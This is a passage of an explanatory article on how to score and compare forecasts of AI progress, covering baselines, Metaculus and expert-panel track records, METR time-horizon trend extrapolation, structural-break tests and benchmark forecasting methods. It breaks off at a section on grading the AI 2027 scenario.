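| 50% | 0.25 | 0% |
| 30% | 0.21 | 16% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 36% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 64% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 81% |

The base rate has to come from earlier or similar cases, because calculating it from the outcomes being scored gives the baseline the benefit of hindsight.

An even spread over the range is a similarly weak baseline for numerical questions. If last year's best score on the AI test was 60%, repeating it gives a ranked probability score of 0.10, which beats the even spread's 0.123. The question writer also chooses the range, and an unnecessarily wide one makes every sensible forecast look skilful.

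Sometimes a much stronger baseline is available, such as the price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The copier line* applied this baseline to ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI systems and human forecasters. Of 527 entries, 437 did significantly worse than if they had copied the market price they were given.

### How often the better forecaster wins

In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Bosse compared a perfect forecaster with a noisy one in simulations for Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast questions about science, technology and politics. Each question had a true probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The perfect forecaster reported that probability, while the noisy forecaster reported it with a random error added to its log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On the log-odds scale, moving from 94.5% to 99.5% is a much larger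 change than moving from 50% to 55%.

With 50 questions, the perfect forecaster had a better log score than the noisiest rival 92% of the time. Against a rival with half as much noise, whose forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, the figure was about 76%. Statistical significance was harder to reach than a better score, as it is for numerical series. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a two-sided 5% test detected the difference less than half the time. A normal approximation based on Bosse's win rates suggests that reaching 80% power would take about 200 questions against the noisiest rival and nearly 800 against the less noisy one.

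Contests with many entrants are even less informative about who is best. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions and measured each contestant's skill by the typical gap between their stated probabilities and the true ones. When two contestants competed, one with a typical gap of 10 percentage points beat one with a gap of 15 points 78% of the time. He then simulated tournaments with 300 contestants, whose gaps were spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The most accurate contestant never won, and the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate.

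This happens because the best forecasters all give nearly the same answers, so their scores are nearly the same. Less accurate contestants' forecasts scatter around the true probabilities, and a few contestants happen to stray towards the actual outcomes on most questions. Suppose all 100 events have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster's losses add up to 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected total of 26, but has about a 15% chance of scoring below 25. Among 100 such contestants, around 15 would beat the perfect forecaster.

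The result depends on how accurate the contestants are. When the gaps ran from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters won more often, though less reliably than one might expect. Aldous also assumed that contestants' errors are independent, which he considers unrealistic because people who read the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. Repeated success is much better evidence of skill than one win. He cites research in which teams of "superforecasters", chosen for their results in earlier tournaments, stayed accurate over hundreds of questions in the following years.

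In September 2026, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. By Aldous's argument, the win is weak evidence that this system is the best forecaster. Comparing teams avoids some of this problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's scale, with a p-value of 0.935. That p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the result is compatible with a true lead of 6 points for either team. In four earlier rounds listed in *AI forecasting in 2026*, the 95% intervals extended 9 to 11 points on either side of the estimate, and the professionals' lead of 8.9 points in late 2024 wasn't statistically significant.

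### Fewer outcomes than questions

Bosse's simulation assumes that every question is independent. The five clinics are not, because a bad flu season could push all of them over capacity. If every pair of loss differences has a correlation of r, then n questions carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, the five clinics are worth 1.7 questions. With r = 0.1, a hundred questions are worth 9.2, and no number of further questions can raise the total above 10. Questions about AI often share a cause in this way, since one new model can raise the scores on many tests at once.

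People who choose their own questions can improve their scores by avoiding difficult ones or by waiting until the answer is nearly clear. A fair comparison of two forecasters uses only questions that both answered at about the same time.

Long-range questions create a different bias, because questions about events that happen early resolve first. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 possible events an even chance of happening within ten years, and these probabilities are correct. If the chance is the same every year, about 19 events will have happened after three years. All 19 came sooner than the forecaster's median date, so a record of only the events that have happened would make a perfect forecaster's dates look far too late. To avoid this, the analyst can score the forecaster's probability that each event would happen by today, and include the 81 that haven't happened. For some questions,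 even this score comes too late. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, gives the example of whether AI will permanently disempower humanity.

Sempere also warns that predicting no change "might do well, until it doesn't". He imagines a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic or similar catastrophe each year. If the baseline forecasts 0% every year and the model forecasts 2%, the baseline's Brier loss minus the model's is −0.0004 in a quiet year and +0.0396 in a pandemic year. One pandemic therefore offsets the baseline's advantage from 99 quiet years. But 82% of ten-year records contain no pandemic, and the baseline leads in all of them. Under the log score, a single pandemic gives the baseline an infinite loss.

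Forecasters may learn the wrong lesson from records made of resolved questions. Sempere suggests that assuming "things will change more slowly than you think" is useful for short-term questions but may mislead people about longer ones.

### Metaculus on AI

In 2023, Metaculus reviewed its resolved questions about AI, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 numerical. It scored the community's median forecast and its own weighted version, which gives more influence to people with better records:

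| Forecast | Brier score, 64 questions | Ranked probability score, 88 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus's weighted version | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline: 50%, or an even spread | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The community's skill was 17% on yes-or-no questions and 44% on numerical ones. An earlier analysis had put its Brier score at 0.237, which Metaculus attributed to a small subset of the questions. The choice of questions therefore changed the score by 0.03, while the community's lead over always forecasting 50% was only 0.043.

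If the forecasts were well calibrated and the questions independent, that lead would be about 1.8 standard errors. A correlation of 0.02 between questions would make the 64 questions equivalent to 28 independent ones and reduce the lead to 1.2 standard errors.

Metaculus also simulated how a perfectly calibrated community would have scored, meaning one whose 30% forecasts come true 30% of the time. Such a community would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the actual score is compatible with good calibration. But someone who always states the correct base rate is also perfectly calibrated. If 29% of the questions had resolved yes, a constant forecast of 29% would have matched the community's score.

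The numerical result is stronger. When Metaculus resampled the questions, luck alone would have produced a score as bad as the even spread's less than 0.1% of the time. This shows that the community knew something about where in the range the answer would fall, but not that it could beat last year's value or a trend line.

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined a contest with cash prizes. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. About 70% of the final forecasts beat a forecast that spread probability evenly, but by a much smaller average margin than on Metaculus's numerical questions overall.

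On average, the tournament forecasts were neither too high nor too low, because forecasters underestimated AI systems' benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Correcting every AI forecast by the average error would have changed nothing, even though the benchmark forecasts were too low. Prieto doubts that some of the other measures matter much for AI progress, since one covered supercomputers used mostly for numerical simulations.

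### The survey of forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI developments up to the end of 2025. Most worked or had studied in AI and expected very capable systems soon. The table compares their median forecasts with a no-change baseline, using starting values that include o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of no change | Error of median |
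|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 47 | 20 |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 48.1 | 12.6 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 16.7 | 0.7 |
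| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | $25.7bn | $14.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The median forecast beat a no-change baseline on six of the seven questions. But everyone knew that benchmark scores and revenue were rising, so a trend would be a more demanding baseline. The revenue question allows a rough comparison with one. Part of the $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, and Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, which is closer to the outcome than the median forecast was, but doubling it gives $12.8 billion, which is further away.

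The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in four areas. OpenAI dropped one area, and the other three questions resolved yes. The median probabilities were 60%, 30% and 65%, for a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. The same forecasts look excellent against a baseline of "no rating will change", which scores 1.0.

The ten resolved questions contain far fewer independent outcomes, perhaps three or four. When OpenAI announced o3, the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7%. Epoch AI notes that the five benchmarks are strongly related. The three risk ratings all depended on one company's assessments of its own models.

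Having 421 respondents doesn't increase the number of resolved questions. Epoch AI compared people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later scored slightly better on the benchmarks, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.39). Even a highly significant difference would have shown only which group did better in 2025, because everyone forecast the same events.

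### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's record is unusually informative because it scored its forecasters against two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the trend. In 2022 it asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about threats to humanity, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that individual participants failed to beat either rule. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend.

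The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On AI, no change would have failed badly, and the participants also expected too little. These are the average probabilities that they gave to the progress that actually occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
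| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic fields) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes reflect the rapid improvement of language models after 2022, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a separate experiment by Steinhardt in which forecasters also greatly underestimated progress between 2021 and 2023. That experiment included MATH too, so it partly counts the same surprise again.

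The participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They therefore didn't underestimate progress in technology generally, and the lesson about AI benchmarks shouldn't be applied to other technologies. Accuracy on the resolved questions also didn't correlate with participants' estimates of long-term risks, so we can't yet use this record to tell whose estimates of those risks to trust.

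The institute's newer panel, which surveys experts regularly, has made similar errors. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems. The 14% forecast corresponds to about two problems, so the 19-point error was a difference of about three problems.

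In spring 2026, the panel's median expert forecast that by the end of the year AI systems would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, a new model had already reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Early results like these exaggerate the bias. A forecast of a year's best score can turn out too low at any time, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year is over, so anyone who checks before then will find only underestimates. The 2025 survey, which ran its full course, had a more balanced record on benchmarks, with two forecasts clearly too low, one too high and two almost exact.

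*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead. These would produce outcomes faster, but asking more questions about the same year has limited value. If 30 milestones in a year have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much information as three independent questions, and adding another 30 raises this only to 3.2. Repeating the original 30 for five years would give the equivalent of about 15, if each year's surprises are independent of the others'.

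## Extrapolating AI capability trends

A forecaster who has too few resolved questions about AI can extend a measured series instead. The best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR gives each system software tasks that people have also been timed on. It then estimates the system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon was about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

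On a log scale, the horizons of the best systems lie close to a straight line. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Repeating the last value would be a very poor forecast for such a series, so the straight line is the baseline that other methods have to beat. The forecaster still has to decide how far back the line should start.

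### Three lines through the same series

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with more tasks and published doubling times for three periods. Applied to Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, they give very different forecasts for a year later:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
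| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17.4 times | 93 hours |

The highest forecast is almost five times the lowest, although all three periods end with the same model. Averaging the slowest and fastest growth rates gives a forecast of 42 hours. METR didn't retest models from before 2023, so the doubling time since 2019 combines old estimates with new ones.

A few more months of data barely changed the estimated doubling times. Poleg's chart of METR's results up to April 2026 gives about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. This stability is weak evidence of which rate will continue, because both sets of figures are based on mostly the same models.

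METR's January estimates include 11 models that set a record when they appeared. Two are versions of GPT-4 from 2023, which leaves about nine for estimating the trend since 2024. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the doubling time since 2024. The interval shows how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but it doesn't account for growth speeding up or slowing down next year.

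Changing only some of the tasks can also alter the forecast considerably. METR's previous set had 170 tasks and the new one has 228. With the previous set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days and Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes. Those figures give a forecast of 49 hours, compared with 93 hours using the new set.

### Choosing a window as a test for a break

People who use the short window believe that growth sped up around 2024, a change economists would call a structural break. If it did, the full series gives a fairly precise estimate of a growth rate that no longer applies, while the recent models give a noisy estimate of the current one. If the change was small, ignoring it can add less error than estimating it, as with growth at the clinic.

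*A near optimal test for structural breaks* (Boot and Pick, 2017) calculates how large a break must be before a forecaster should discard the older data. If the date of the break is known, keeping and discarding the older data give equally accurate forecasts when the true change equals the standard error of the estimated change. A forecaster can conclude at the 5% level that the recent data alone will forecast better only if the estimated change exceeds 2.65 standard errors. Clark and McCracken found the same threshold for an extra predictor, for the same reason.

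When the date of the break is unknown, recent data are less useful because the forecaster may cut the series in the wrong place. The break-even change is about 3 standard errors if the break comes 15% of the way through the series, and about 1.2 if it comes 85% of the way through. The 5% thresholds are 4.9 standard errors for the early break, 4.1 for one halfway through and 3.4 for the late one, compared with only about 3 for an ordinary test for a break at an unknown date.

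Boot and Pick applied their test to a large collection of economic and financial series. Breaks that mattered for forecasting were a third to a half as common as the ordinary test suggested. Adjusting forecasts only for those breaks gave a substantially lower average squared error than adjusting for every break the ordinary test found.

Anyone who chose 2024 as the break date after looking at METR's chart should use the thresholds for an unknown date. OpenAI's release of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 is an independent reason to expect a break at about that time. But it doesn't show how large any break was, and thresholds derived from large samples are only approximate for a dozen models.

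The forecaster can also average the two growth rates. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich derived the best weights in 2013, and Boot and Pick show that they depend only on W, the squared ratio of the change to its standard error. The full series gets a weight of 1/(1 + W) and the recent part gets the rest, as when shrinking a single estimate. Applied to METR's slowest and fastest rates, the weights give these forecasts:

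| Change in standard errors | W | Weight on the full series | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 19 hours |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 42 hours |
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 68 hours |
| 3 | 9 | 10% | 79 hours |

These weights assume that the date of the break is known. If the forecaster has to estimate the date, the weights on recent data are too large, and for small breaks the average is less accurate than a forecast from the full series alone. Pesaran and colleagues got better results by also averaging over the possible dates.

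Equal weights are attractive here because the two lines are so far apart. If one line is exactly right, the average misses by half the distance between them on a log scale, so its squared error is a quarter of the wrong line's. A forecaster who picks one line has to be right more than three times out of four to do better on average.

### Checking the lines against later models

The March 2025 paper allows a real-time test, because it already suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the possible change as a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four. The newest model in that paper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, whose horizon METR now puts at 60 minutes. Starting from there, the two rates give these forecasts, in minutes:

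| Model | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's estimate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 71 | 80 | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 102 | 152 | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 146 | 283 | 320 (170–729) |

The faster line was closer all three times, though it was still too low. But all three comparisons start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR's interval for that model's time horizon runs from 32 to 106 minutes. If the true horizon was 106 minutes, the slower line would have been closer all three times.

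Claude Opus 4.6 appeared about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. By then, the doubling time since 2019 implied a time horizon of about 7 hours, and the doubling time since 2024 implied about 9. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours that contains both forecasts. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on its ability. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in those months might be a statistical artefact.

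*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR last extended this version of the chart in May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos. METR's tracker listed the model's time horizon as at least 16 hours, compared with forecasts of about 9 and 15 hours for a model released in April. This favours the faster line. However, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and all the forecasts for November 2026 are above that limit.

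METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, almost exactly a year after Opus 4.5. The rest of the title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. A horizon measured on the new tasks isn't a clean test of which January line was right, because even January's smaller change of tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

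### Curves that bend

A straight line on a log scale means exponential growth, but other curves also fit these data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 record-setting models. A sigmoid rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off at a ceiling. The paper estimated that the curve had already passed its inflection point, where it is steepest and halfway to its ceiling, on 6 June 2025.

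Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve, which means typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. This comparison unfairly favours the sigmoid, because both curves were scored on the data used to fit them and the sigmoid has an extra parameter. The errors are also measured in minutes, so they depend mostly on a few recent models with long horizons. METR instead fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that curves fitted with different losses aren't directly comparable.

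The implied ceiling is a better test. On the tasks METR used at the time, horizons around June 2025 were about 100 minutes (94 for o3 in April and 109 for Grok 4 in July). A sigmoid that had reached half its ceiling by then would level off at around 200 minutes. The last model in the fitted data was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November 2025. Opus 4.5 came out five days later and scored 289 minutes on the same tasks, though its interval was wide enough to include 200. The result for Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, contradicted the simple sigmoid because the whole interval was above the ceiling.

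Ge and colleagues used the sigmoid to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a rigorous forecast. They also proposed a more elaborate model that multiplies two sigmoids, one for the ability of the basic language model and one for the improvement from training it to reason. The inflection points are in November 2024 for basic ability and on 6 June 2026 for reasoning. If each new technique levels off but another takes its place, overall growth can look exponential for years and then stop when new techniques run out.

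The two-part model had a squared error of 204 with sigmoids and 2,875 with exponentials, which Ge and colleagues take as support for sigmoids. But the exponential version can reproduce a single exponential curve almost exactly if the contribution of reasoning is close to zero. Its squared error was still eight times that of METR's single curve, probably because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the results on individual tasks instead of minimising errors in minutes. These squared errors are therefore better evidence about the fitting method than about the shape of AI progress.

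METR's November 2026 results are some evidence against an early plateau, but they can't rule out the two-part model, because a slowdown that began in June would hardly be visible yet.

Few models can help to distinguish the curves. Well before its inflection point, a sigmoid is almost identical to an exponential curve. If x is the time relative to the inflection, in units of the time in which the early curve grows by a factor of 2.7, then

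sigmoid / exponential = 1 / (1 + eˣ)

The sigmoid is 12% lower than the exponential it initially follows at x = −2, 27% lower at x = −1, and 50% lower at the inflection. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from about half the estimate to more than double it, so a single model before the inflection provides almost no evidence about which curve is right. Only three of the 15 models (Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) came out after 6 June 2025. METR tested all three on the same tasks, so they provide fewer than three independent observations.

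Growth could also be faster than exponential. Suppose the horizon doubles in the next 130 days and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table compares this with a constant doubling time of 130 days:

| Years ahead | Growth with constant doubling time | Growth with shrinking doubling time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 times | 8.7 times | 1.25 |
| 2 | 49 times | 227 times | 4.6 |
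| 3 | 343 times | 189,000 times | 550 |

The accelerating curve becomes infinite after about 3.6 years, but in the first year the two curves differ by much less than METR's margin of error for a single model. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a year of data which curve is right, although the arrival-date forecasts built on this series depend heavily on it.

METR's original paper found that the exponential curve fitted substantially better than a hyperbola, which grows faster than exponentially, but it compared them on the same data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues argue for a plateau but write that data alone can't rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth. Moss makes a more general claim in the title of a February 2026 critique, "METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories", which Nguyen and Fithian cite.

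### Errors in the horizons

To calculate a horizon, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty rose steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement in AI than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

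They tested the curve on groups of related tasks held out from fitting. On average, it predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from systems whose METR horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes, and the curve put some of these systems' horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual systems, the difference in accuracy between the curve and the line was too uncertain to establish. As with shrinkage, the case for the more complex model depends on pooling results from many systems.

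The correction has little effect on the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. The straight line therefore seems to describe steady growth in ability quite well, while the conversion into hours is less certain. The longest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours, so a forecast of 93 hours assumes that difficulty keeps rising with human time in the same way beyond that, which nobody has measured.

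An error in the latest model's measured horizon changes both the growth rate and the starting point of a forecast. GPT-4o, from May 2024, has a horizon of about 5 minutes in METR's new tests. Opus 4.5, released 560 days later, has a horizon of 320 minutes, which is six doublings. Extending that trend gives 80 hours for November 2026. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was 170 minutes, the bottom of its interval, the forecast falls to 28 hours. If it was 729 minutes, the top, the forecast rises to 313 hours. Fitting a line through all the models reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

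Testing more AI systems won't correct errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the tasks, METR used an expert's estimate because it had no valid measured time. The problem is worst at the task lengths the best systems now reach, because METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer. If the experts overestimated how long those tasks take, the estimated horizons of all the latest systems are too long and recent growth looks too fast.

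Repeating a test adds less information than one might expect. When a system attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

A forecaster also has to decide whether horizons on these tasks are the right quantity to predict. In METR's November 2026 tests, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extending METR's line greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. He uses OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of tasks completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months at one company is a very short record and doesn't test forecasts of METR's own measure, but it is still a good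 reason not to read a forecast of 93 hours as a prediction about two weeks of ordinary work.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's capabilities index provides a second series. Individual benchmarks last only a year or two before the best systems get nearly everything right, so Ho and colleagues developed a way to join them into one scale. They fitted the formula

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

where σ is the sigmoid function, C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A system with C equal to D scores 50%. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and no information about dates.

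The capability of the best systems nevertheless rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that rate, they gained the difference between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65) roughly every two years. Ho and colleagues also found a close relationship between this scale and METR's horizons. By their formula, growth of 0.55 units a year corresponds to the horizon doubling about every four months.

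The choice of window matters here too. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line that could bend once, its slope rose in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, equivalent to a fall in the horizon doubling time from 6.4 months to 3.3. They also extended the line from September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, because they considered that date the hardest possible test. The extended line slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

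The evidence for an acceleration is weaker than the two growth rates suggest. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it found one 38% of the time on average. Even if the method always detected real accelerations, a positive result would raise an initial probability of 50% only to 72%. The 1.95-fold increase in the real data also falls short of their own threshold for an acceleration, which is at least a doubling of the growth rate.

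The index and METR's series measure many of the same AI systems, so the index isn't an independent check. If reasoning models caused a lasting acceleration in 2024, or only a one-off jump, the change would appear in both.

There may have been another break since. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of AI development at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that on Anthropic's version of the index, capability had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On a log scale, that is about 4 standard errors from no change. Boot and Pick's thresholds are 2.65 for a known date and between about 3.4 and 4.1 for an unknown date in the second half of a series. As a rough guide, the acceleration clears the threshold easily if there was a reason in advance to choose October 2025,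 and is borderline if someone found that date in the data.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers easily checked tasks. The estimate also depends on which models are included. The commentator thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it was about 1.7 before METR added the newest unreleased models. If unreleased models are dated by the end of their training and earlier models by their release, that difference alone will make the line steeper at the end.

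A forecaster who starts a new trend line after every apparent acceleration will have fewer and fewer AI models to fit it to. But if the accelerations are real, keeping the original line will make the forecasts consistently too low. Averaging the growth rates from several time windows limits both problems.

### Six methods for forecasting benchmarks

Forecasters try to improve on a trend line with more elaborate methods that use extra information. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to predict the best AI systems' benchmark scores. Each starts from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two predict the benchmark score directly with a sigmoid curve. The other four first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a benchmark score. That measure is either the model's Elo rating, based on people's votes between pairs of AI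 answers, or a common factor that summarises scores on several benchmarks.

They back-tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, sorting the models by date into four groups and predicting each of the last three groups from all the earlier ones. These are the typical errors, as root mean squares on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From computing power |
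|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through the Elo rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through the common factor | 0.082 | 0.105 |

The best method's mean squared error is 25% lower than the second-best method's, a ratio of 1.34. By Ashley's figures, the ratio would have to be at least 1.41 to be significant with 20 forecasts, even if the two methods' errors had a correlation of 0.9. Three test periods and six benchmarks give at most 18 combinations. These are far from independent, because the same few record-setting models determine the results on every benchmark. If each pair of combinations had a correlation of 0.3, all 18 would give about as much information as three independent forecasts.

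The back-test therefore can't show which of the better methods is best. The evidence against forecasting from computing power through Elo is stronger, because that method's mean squared error is almost six times the best method's, but one bad test period could still explain the gap.

None of the six methods is a no-change forecast, which repeats the last record and may be hard to beat over test periods as short as two months. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, the no-change forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.085 one month ahead on a different benchmark, so an error of 0.082 isn't obviously impressive. The best method's error was a third lower than that of the direct forecast from release date, which is a trend line with a ceiling. But without a no-change forecast to compare against, it's unclear how much of the best method's accuracy required a model.

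For their own forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo, the second-best combination, because Elo ratings were available for nearly all the leading models. They predicted scores for January 2026 on three benchmarks that test AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. One set of forecasts was for agents run with a simple common program, and the other was for the best publicly reported agents. Outcomes from the Epoch AI survey described earlier make it possible to score them:

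| Benchmark | No change from end of 2024 | Forecast, simple program | Forecast, best agents | Best result by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | – | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast of 87% was 6 points too high. The 54% forecast can't be compared with the outcome because the best agents used much more than the simple program. On Cybench, the forecast for the best agents was 16 points too low.

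The RE-Bench forecast was the clearest miss. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to reach a score of 1, the level of a human expert, around December 2026, but it did so about a year earlier. Their 95% interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, included the outcome but was too wide to be useful for planning. They had less reason to trust this forecast, because METR had made little effort to get the best performance out of the models whose scores they used.

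The forecasts beat the no-change baseline on all three benchmarks. They were also slightly closer than the survey's median respondent on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but much further off on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low. Two of the three results fit that warning, but the results aren't independent, because all three depended on the same year of progress by the same few companies.

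## Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

Forecasters can score an extrapolated capability trend within a year or two, but they can't yet score a forecast that AI will automate its own development in 2040. The only evidence so far is that another year has passed without it, which is almost as likely under a forecast with a median date of 2040 as under one with a median date of 2090.

Predictions about the years before advanced AI arrives can partly compensate for a short track record, but few forecasters make them. Anthropic, for example, has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at about 6% and calls it unfortunate that Anthropic didn't also predict intermediate steps.

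The best-documented exception is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a research group, published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company automates coding in early 2027 and builds superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people, by the end of that year. The scenario includes enough figures for 2025 and 2026 that its authors could grade it later.

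### Grading the first year

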